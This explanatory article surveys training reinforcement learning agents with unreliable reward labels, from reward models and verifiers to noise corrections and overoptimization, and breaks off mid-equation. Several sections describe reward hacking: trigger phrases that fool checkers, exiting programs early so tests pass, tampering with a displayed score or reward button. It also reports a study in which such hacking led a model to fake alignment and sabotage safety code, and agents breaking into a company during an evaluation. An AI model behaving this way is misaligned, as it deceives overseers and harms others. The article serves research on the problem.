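# Training powerful reinforcement learning agents without reliable reward labels

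## What makes a reward label unreliable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game or attempt at a task. The reward is a number that scores what the agent did, either at every step or once at the end. Over many episodes, training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

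Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as his simplest example. The state is the temperature of the room, the possible actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy switches the heater at random and the temperature swings about. After enough episodes the policy settles on heating the room when it is cold. In symbols, training looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

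$$\sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer's purpose enters this expression only through $r$. If $r$ is wrong, a better learning algorithm just gets to the wrong behaviour sooner.

A thermostat's reward is easy to specify using a thermometer, but most useful work has no such simple measure of success. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that games come with a score, but answering emails or running a business does not, and success at those tasks is defined only by the user's intentions. An overseer therefore has to judge the agent's behaviour. The overseer can be a person, a model, or a person helped by models, and its judgement is called a reward label when it serves as the agent's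 reward in training. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at UC Berkeley, sketched a way to train powerful agents even though good labels are scarce, using four techniques that address different weaknesses in the labels.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Having a person score everything an agent does is impractical when the agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The paper instead trains a second neural network, called the reward model, to stand in for the person. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to raise the reward that this model predicts. Meanwhile, the system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better, that they are equally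 good, or that they can't be compared. The system trains the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far as the agent continues to learn. This method trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

They asked for comparisons because people found these easier to give than numerical scores in some domains. But an agent needs a number. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which gives every item a hidden score and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at

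$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores. (For a clip, the score is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps.) Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the judge will prefer the first answer with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Fitting the model means choosing its parameters so that the comparisons people actually made come out as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. Here that is about 0.31 if the judge did prefer the first answer and about 1.31 if the judge went the other way. Elo ratings in chess work similarly: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

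A reward model's prediction of which of two answers a person will prefer depends only on the gap between their scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, as do any other scores one point apart, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. The labels are also relative. Lambert notes that the preferred answer in a pair is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

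Leike and colleagues say this arrangement is attractive because it separates what to achieve from how to achieve it. The reward model represents the goal and the agent learns how to reach it, so the person only needs to recognise a good result, not know how to produce one. The technique became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to train the chatbot ChatGPT. In RLHF for a language model, the state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the episode usually ends after that answer, with one reward for the complete text.

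### Verifiers in place of judges

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can work without a reward model. A verifier, usually a short program, checks each answer and returns 1 or 0. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and a program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77. For code, the verifier is a set of unit tests that run the model's program on known cases. The tests might check that a Fibonacci function returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

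*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating such problems automatically, describes the training loop. The model produces a group of answers to a question, the verifier marks each one as a pass or a fail, and the update makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all the answers get the same mark, the model learns nothing from the question. According to Lambert, many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

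A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains how this changes the problem. With human comparisons, the hard part is estimating a hidden reward from noisy answers. With a verifier, there is much less noise, but successes may be rare, and the hard part is finding them. A verifier is also harder to exploit. A program that runs tests "can't be flattered", in the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the policy can find. Developers seem to agree. In RLHF they normally add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model, which limits how far it can exploit those errors. Lambert reports that many of them dropped the penalty once they moved to verifiers.

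RLVR does not fully solve the problem of unreliable labels, though. As *What Broke & Why* acknowledges, there is no program to check most of what people mean by a helpful answer. And where a verifier does exist, it establishes only that an answer passes its checks. A "Fibonacci function" that merely stores and returns the three values 0, 1 and 55 would pass all three tests above and earn the full reward.

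### The reward engineering problem

Christiano began in 2016 with a problem that sets most practical difficulties aside. An agent A acts in some environment and produces a transcript τ of the episode. The designer gives τ a reward r between 0 and 1, and trains A to make r as large as possible. An overseer H is smarter than A and makes good decisions, and the designer may consult H any number of times, and use any other tool, to compute r. The problem is to choose r so that A's best strategy is to make good decisions too. Christiano called this the reward engineering problem, a name he took from Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher.

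The assumptions are deliberately generous. Christiano accepted that such an evaluation might take far too many resources to run on every episode, and he left that difficulty to other techniques. The remaining question is whether a wise judge with unlimited time is enough. Without a practical solution to this problem, he considered it unlikely that anyone could train robustly beneficial agents by reinforcement learning at all. He knew of three basic approaches.

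**Direct supervision** trains A to get high scores from H, who reads and scores a transcript or compares two. This works if H is better informed than A about what is good, because A's best strategy is then to aim at what really is good. H can be smarter than A without being better informed, because A carried out the computation that produced the action and H may have no access to it. A could, for example, pass off a copied picture as an original. A might also find an action that exploits one of H's blind spots. Christiano hoped that such tricks would work only on an overseer who does not know how the agent arrived at the action. If so, the remedy for both problems would be some way of showing H what went on inside A.

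**Imitation learning** has H do the task and trains A to produce transcripts that look like H's. In Christiano's example, H stacks blocks into a tower quickly, and the tower stands 99% of the time. A is clumsier, and its tower falls whenever it stacks quickly, so it should go slowly. But H never goes slowly, so a slow, successful A resembles nothing in H's record, while a fast A whose tower falls at least resembles the 1% of cases in which H's tower fell. A good imitator is therefore likely to stack fast and fail. H could slow down to set an example that A can follow, but finding a method within A's abilities may be harder than doing the task, because H would need to understand A's limits in detail. Christiano had proposed a procedure to help H do this but was not at all sure it could work.

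Measuring resemblance is also difficult. The most plausible method he saw was to train a discriminator, a network that classifies transcripts as A's or H's, and to reward A for fooling it. But A can deceive the discriminator about hidden facts as easily as it can deceive an overseer. The designer cannot fix this by giving the discriminator access to A's internal workings, because it has to classify each transcript without being told whose it is.

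**Inverse reinforcement learning** also starts from H's behaviour, but it tries to infer the reward function that H is roughly maximising and then trains A on that function. If H always builds perfect towers, H's behaviour contains no evidence about imperfect ones, such as whether a builder who cannot make a tower both tall and stable should prefer height or stability. The designer could ask H, but would then need an explicit model of how H's statements relate to H's goals, which is much more complicated than fitting a function to behaviour. Christiano was more concerned that if the inferred reward function is a learned network that scores transcripts, it is in effect a direct supervisor and has all the weaknesses of one. A reward function defined over possible states of the world might avoid this, but only for agents that plan with an explicit model of the world, and he did not know whether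 the most effective agents would plan this way.

Christiano chose direct supervision more or less by elimination. Inverse reinforcement learning tends to turn back into it, and imitation leaves no obvious place for the extra information that H needs. Later practice has largely favored direct supervision too. In Lambert's description of current training, models first imitate sample answers to learn the format and basic skills. Reinforcement learning on comparisons and on verifiers follows, and both are direct supervision. This gives Christiano's choice only limited support, because nobody has yet tried it with an overseer like H.

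### Four ways for a label to fail

Real overseers are much less capable than H. The contractors who compared pairs of clips for Christiano and colleagues had a task description of one or two sentences and typically spent three to five seconds on each pair. Labels from such overseers can go wrong in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Some labels are sound but take too much time or money to give often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that cleans an office. Its designers care about how happy the user would be after a few hours of detailed inspection, but in every episode they can check only whether any dirt is visible. Even quick judgements take a long time in total. At the contractors' pace, judging every clip in a thousand hours of play once would take 750 to 2,500 hours. For language models, Lambert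 estimates that a smaller contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000. Comparisons are most useful when the answers come from a model closely related to the one in training, so the data become less useful as models change. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is meant for this problem. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes and has to use the others to learn nearly as fast as if it had seen every reward.

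Other labels are wrong at random. People get tired or press the wrong key, even when the right answer is obvious. To allow for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of human responses are coin flips, which caps the model's confidence at 95% however large the gap between two scores. If the gap is 5, the penalty for a single slip by the judge is about 5.0 under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, enough to move the scores noticeably in the wrong direction, and about 2.9 with the allowance. This is the mildest of the four failures, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels. When each label needs to be reliable, the closest of Christiano's techniques is amplification, which in its simplest use asks the overseer the same question many times and combines the answers.

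Systematic labeling errors do not cancel out. Lambert lists several in human comparisons, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's stated opinions. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the reward model learn the bias more precisely, and the policy can then exploit it.

Reinforcement learning can exploit mistaken labels because it searches for high reward, whether the reward is high because the behaviour is good or because the label is wrong. In another example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Or its designers might notice that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach, only for it to pour bleach down the drain. This is usually called reward hacking. It also makes a reward model's accuracy before training a poor guide to its accuracy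 afterwards. A reward model that misjudges one kind of answer in ten thousand scores very well on a test set, but if the policy learns to give that kind of answer every time, the reward model is wrong every time. The proposed answer is adversarial training, in which a second system searches for behaviour that the reward model scores highly and a human would score low, and the reward model trains on the examples it finds.

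In the last case, the overseer cannot judge the work. Leike and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They acknowledge exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may take as much knowledge as giving it, though they think that also asking for an explanation makes evaluation easier again. The assumption seems weaker for harder work, such as Christiano's example of designing the layout of a city. People can use their labels to train a system to write plans that sound good to them, but not plans that are better in ways they can't recognise, and trying out the plans would cost billions of dollars. If the overseer lacks a fact that the agent had when it acted, the proposed remedy is informed oversight, which gives the overseer access to what the agent knew. If the overseer lacks the ability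 to judge, the proposed remedy is again amplification, in a more ambitious form that builds a stronger judge out of many calls to a weaker one. In ALBA, Christiano's full proposal, amplification supplies the smarter overseer that the reward engineering problem assumes.

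## How much harm do wrong rewards do?

A verifier that returns 1 or 0 can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Both mistakes are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. These had most often been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Language models that act as judges usually make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

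Gupta and Joshi conclude that these rates matter less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the mistakes. A simple model of a noisy verifier helps explain why.

### Random errors

Let $r$ be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the verifier gives. Call the false-positive rate $\rho_0$ and the false-negative rate $\rho_1$. The model assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on its wording or on the question. A wrong answer then earns $\rho_0$ on average. A correct answer earns 1 except when the verifier wrongly rejects it, so it earns $1-\rho_1$ on average. One formula covers both cases:

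$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r$$

Suppose that $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$. Correct answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but correct answers still earn more, so a policy that maximises the observed reward also maximises the true one. Training needs more samples to tell the answers apart. This holds as long as $\rho_0+\rho_1$ is below 1. When the sum is exactly 1, both kinds of answer earn the same on average, so training can't distinguish them. Above 1, training favours wrong answers. With $\rho_0=0.6$ and $\rho_1=0.5$, a wrong answer earns 0.6 on average and a correct one 0.5.

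Experimental results are roughly consistent with this. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which leaves an average gap of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. It learned nothing when half the rewards were reversed.

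The formula is worse at predicting how much performance a particular training run will lose. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed in the same experiment when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, although the gap was still 0.4. False positives also seem to do more harm than false negatives. In a code-generation experiment with the gap held at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

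### Correcting the reward

If the designer knows the two error rates, the formula can be run backwards:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

In the example, an accepted answer now gets $0.9/0.7$, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets $-0.1/0.7$, or about −0.14. A correct answer is accepted 80% of the time, so its average reward is $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14$, which is 1. A wrong answer averages $0.1\times1.29-0.9\times0.14$, which is 0. The correction restores the true rewards only on average. It doesn't identify which individual verdicts were mistaken, and dividing by 0.7 makes the random scatter about 43% larger. If the gap were 0.1, dividing by it would make the scatter ten times larger.

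Now suppose a certain phrase makes the verifier accept any answer. A wrong answer with this phrase earns 1 every time, while a correct answer without it earns 0.8 on average. After the correction, the wrong answer earns about 1.29 and the correct one averages 1, so the wrong answer still earns more. Estimating the error rates more accurately wouldn't help, because the correction applies the same increasing linear function to every reward and so can't change their order. The error rate measured before training is also a poor guide to this risk, since a phrase that is rare then can end up in every answer.

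*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed this "backward" correction for RLVR, along with a "forward" correction that needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho_1$. The forward correction multiplies the update from each accepted answer by $\rho_1$ and the update from each rejected answer by $\rho_1-1$, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. For a correct answer, the average multiplier is $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, so on average its own updates don't directly change its probability. For a wrong answer, it is $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$, so training makes the answer less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, correct answers become more likely. The forward correction is more stable when the noise is heavy because it never divides by a small number.

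Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind much RLVR, complicates both corrections. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Together, these steps cancel any linear change to the rewards, including the backward correction. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the division. In their default version of the backward correction, they still subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group. This subtraction cancels $\rho_0$, so the correction only makes the update larger, by a factor of $1/0.7$ in the example. Some of its measured benefit may therefore come from the changed normalisation and step size rather than from knowing the error rates.

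Both corrections helped a lot when the noise was artificial. Cai and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with the error rates used above, 0.1 and 0.2, and report that each correction performed almost as well as training on clean rewards. The gains were smaller with a real rule-based checker. They estimated its false-negative rate by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the checker's rejected answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised for mathematics, averaged 25.2% on six benchmarks before training, 41.1% after training on the checker's uncorrected rewards, and 43.1% with the forward correction. Across four models, the forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points.

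Cai and colleagues also replaced the checker with a language-model judge, which did worse on all four models. Llama-3.2-3B finished at 8.7%, below the 12.6% it had scored with no training.

Real errors often depend on what the answer looks like, which breaks the error model's main assumption. Cai and colleagues tested this by setting the false-negative rate to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Without correction, the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the forward correction, it rose to 31.9%. This is encouraging, but the test included no trick that lets wrong answers pass every time. Their analysis also shows that errors tied to an answer's style leave a bias that the correction does not remove.

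### Can a model learn from random or wrong rewards?

Some results from 2025 suggested that reward quality hardly matters. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics questions with several different rewards, some deliberately useless. Before this training, the model answered 49.4% of MATH-500 correctly.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
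|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The "incorrect" set contains only the questions where the model's most common answer was wrong. Training rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer.

The coin flip is the strangest case because it rewards correct and wrong answers equally often ($\rho_0=\rho_1=0.5$), so the gain cannot have come from information in the reward. Shao and colleagues found that the same rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. The cause seems to be something Qwen had before this training began.

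One possible explanation is the model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with useless rewards raised the share to about 90% or more. This increase can explain only part of the gain. If each style had kept its original accuracy, even a model that wrote code every time would have scored 60.9%, about ten points below the model trained with coin-flip rewards.

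Shao and colleagues later attributed the way random rewards strengthen a model's existing habits to clipping, a limit that GRPO places on how far an update can change the probability of an output. Under random rewards, increases and decreases in probability should cancel out. They argue that clipping affects the two unequally, which leaves a net push towards whatever the model already does often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, on the grounds that the clipping effect is too small to explain the result and that some other models also gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt matters. It found that random-reward training on strings of random tokens had sharply different results depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

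The size of the gains is also in doubt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to contamination, because the model had probably seen the test questions in its earlier training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported lower starting scores than official releases or standardised evaluations did, which would make any later gain look bigger.

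Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the separate claim that models can learn from wrong answers. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels from Shao and colleagues and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise the right answer in a different form.

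They then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer it could find for each problem. A program and a GPT-5 judge compared the supposedly wrong labels with these lists, and the researchers inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems whose labels were wrong. In the last sample of 100, the researchers found no mistakes by the judge.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower after training on this set than after training on clean labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition benchmark. It did no better than a model trained only to put its answer in a box. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts, which suggests that training narrowed what it could do. Averaged over the benchmarks, the drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to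 9.8 at 100%.

So truly wrong labels do harm. Zhu and Kang's "random" condition gave each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its answer key, so correct answers were almost never rewarded, and the model fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. They did not test coin-flip rewards, and their result does not explain why those seemed to help Qwen.

These wrong labels were also harder to correct than random flips. They came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could easily reproduce them, and it earned on average 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on clean ones. When half the labels were wrong, Cai and colleagues' forward correction brought no consistent improvement, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rates. On a mislabelled question, the verifier rejects the correct answer and accepts the same wrong one every time, so extra samples cannot average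 out the error.

Zhu and Kang found similar losses with ordinary human mistakes. They rechecked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when they trained on the original labels than on the corrected ones. This gives a designer with a limited budget a reason to check answer keys before trying noise-correcting algorithms.

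### Tricks that the policy can find

A mislabelled question can harm what the model learns about that question and perhaps similar ones, but a trick that fools the checker on every question can do much more harm. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a deliberately broken checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

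The harm a trick does depends on how much more reward it earns than the policy's usual answers and on how often the untrained policy uses it. The product of the two predicted the loss of accuracy. The policy did not learn to use a trick that worked only half the time. This fits the example above, where training would favor a correct answer earning 0.8 over a phrase earning 0.5 on average. On hard problems, however, the policy may be right only one time in ten, and even an unreliable trick would earn more reward than trying to solve them.

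The same thing happens without deliberate sabotage. In one study in the survey, a language-model judge tended to approve answers that began as if they were about to reason, and after training against it, 94% of outputs read "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers that the judge accepted. Whether a run collapses can depend on chance, because the policy first has to produce an output that exploits the judge, so one run without problems is fairly weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

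Models do not always learn to exploit flaws in the reward. Some tests in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, accept incorrect programs. Models trained on these tests received about 8 points more reward than they should have, but their accuracy on other problems barely changed. The number of incorrect programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, apparently because there was no simple trick to find.

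Occasional trustworthy checks help less than one might hope. In the arithmetic experiments, when a sound checker replaced the broken one on every tenth step, training was delayed rather than stalled. A sound check was needed on every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept using the trick. However, the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters.

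### Over-optimising a reward model

Learned reward models have a more gradual form of this problem. Many small errors add up as the policy moves towards them, rather than one phrase always working. Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a policy against only a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

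The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, $d$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the change in gold score was

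$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=2.5$ with a gain of 1.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At $d=5$ the gain is gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000.

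Ordinary noise does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for good answers and partly for lucky noise. If the noise varies as much as the true quality does, half of each gain in the proxy score is real, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues infer from the decline that the proxy's errors either were not normally distributed or were not just noise. The same distinction between ordinary noise and other errors applies to verifiers.

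Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, although the experiment compared only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also tested the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It worked like stopping early and did not raise the best gold score at a given distance from that model, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

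*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. These methods have the same problem because the comparisons are still an imperfect record of what people want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the number of comparisons matters. In their theory, which they checked with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion, the achievable gain grows roughly as

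$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. Buying more labels raises the ceiling, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and so raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. More of the same data is therefore a slow way to improve a reward model, which is one argument for adversarial training.

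### When hacking spreads beyond the task

The harm discussed so far has been poor performance on the task itself. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggests that the harm can extend beyond the task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues first gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early with an exit code that makes the tests appear to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to such cheating.

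The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. In tests, it pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had harmful goals, and tried to sabotage code for AI safety research. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

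One remedy was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but much less of the other misbehaviour followed. The researchers think the model had learned to associate cheating with being a badly behaved system in general, and that permission weakened the link. If so, the side effects of a wrong reward depend partly on how the training presents the rewarded behaviour. The experiment made hacking more likely than normal by supplying the tricks and choosing vulnerable tasks, so it is better evidence of what can follow from hacking than of how often it does.

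Agents' interest in a scorer can also have consequences outside training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber-security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that August that this interest seemed to be the main reason.

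## Can an agent learn when most of its experience carries no reward?

Since wrong rewards can do this much harm, a designer might prefer a few careful labels to many less reliable ones. The agent then has to learn mostly from experience that nobody has scored. Christiano described this setting in a May 2016 blog post, *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward after a labelled episode, but the reward for an unlabelled episode stays hidden. The episodes are otherwise the same, and the agent should do well in both kinds.

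The setting has two versions. With random labels, the overseer scores each episode with the same probability, say 1%. With active learning, the agent can ask for the reward of any episode, and it tries to keep both its requests and its total training time low.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can discard the unscored episodes and learn from the rest. But if it needs 100,000 scored episodes and the overseer scores 1%, the agent has to play 10 million. The research problem is how to use the other 99%.

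### Why the labels can be expensive

To compare algorithms, Christiano proposed charging one unit for each episode and a further 1,000 for each label. With $N$ episodes and $F$ labels, the cost is

$$N + 1000F$$

If each label counts as 1,000 episodes, an agent that learns a task in 100,000 episodes with 100 labels uses the equivalent of 200,000 episodes, half of it for the labels. Labeling every episode would raise the total to 100.1 million, about 500 times as much. The semi-supervised agent could even take a million episodes to learn with the same 100 labels, and the total would still be only 1.1 million. The figure of 1,000 is a convention, but it shows how much each label can add to the total when there are few of them.

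When the true reward can take a lot of effort to evaluate, signals that are easy to collect can serve as evidence about it instead of replacing it. Suppose a user presses a button whenever the agent does a task well. If the reward is the number of presses, the agent can score highly by pressing the button itself. In the semi-supervised version, the reward is the user's careful verdict on a few episodes. The agent still observes the button in every episode, and it learns from the labelled ones that a press usually goes with a good verdict. When the user reviews an episode in which the agent pressed the button itself, the verdict is bad, and the agent can learn that such presses don't indicate good work.

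Amodei and colleagues suggested a similar test with Atari games. The agent would see the real reward only a few times and otherwise rely on the score shown on the screen. In a harder variant, the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one.

This protection works only if a labelled episode contains the tampering. If the agent tampers in 1% of episodes and the overseer labels 100 at random, the chance of missing every case is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If it tampers in 0.1%, the chance is about 90%. Training may then make tampering more common, because the presses still look like evidence of success. If the overseer keeps labelling throughout training, it should eventually catch the tampering, since a trick that appears in every episode will be in the next labelled one. The overseer should also wait until episodes end before choosing which to label. Otherwise the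 agent could learn to behave well only when it expects a label.

### Four ways to use an unlabelled episode

The most direct method, as in RLHF, is to predict the missing rewards with a reward model fitted to the labelled episodes.

Pseudo-labelling also uses the predictions to improve the reward model. The model predicts labels for the unlabelled episodes and is trained on them together with the real labels, usually after low-confidence predictions are discarded. This can help when behaviour falls into natural groups. If a few real labels show that one group is good and another bad, the unlabelled episodes show where the boundary between them lies.

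Unlabelled episodes also show how the environment works. Suppose a label gives a reward of 1 for reaching a certain room, and unlabelled episodes show that a corridor always leads there. With a discount of $\gamma=0.9$, the agent can work out that standing in the corridor is worth 0.9, even though no label covered the corridor.

Finally, the agent can use unlabelled episodes to decide which labels to request. A common method is to train several reward models on the same labels, then request labels for the behaviour on which their predictions differ most. Where the predictions are similar, another label would probably improve the models little.

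Treating a missing reward as zero is a poor alternative, because the agent then counts every attempt without feedback as a failure. Lin (2020), in *Online Semi-Supervised Learning in Contextual Bandits with Episodic Reward*, tested this on a task where an agent identifies handwritten digits and only sometimes learns whether it was right. With feedback 10% of the time, a standard algorithm that treated missing feedback as zero got 8.4% right, slightly worse than random guessing. Filling in the missing feedback by grouping similar images raised this to 31.3%. But a different grouping method reached only 9.6%, so the benefit depended on whether the groups matched the digits.

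### Early experiments with robots and games

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can see rewards in some environments but not in others. For example, a robot might learn in a laboratory full of sensors and then work in homes without them. In one simulation, a cheetah-like robot received rewards for jumping a wall 0.2 metres high. It then had to learn, without rewards, to jump a 0.5-metre wall.

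Their method first trains a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning where rewards are available, and records its runs. It then tries out a policy in the unlabelled environments and fits a reward function $R$ that favours the recorded runs over the new ones. The policy trains on this reward, produces more runs, and the last two steps repeat. This is inverse reinforcement learning with the agent's own past successes in place of human demonstrations. The fit assumes that the probability of a run $\tau$ is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, and maximises the average over the recorded runs of

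$$R(\tau) - \log Z$$

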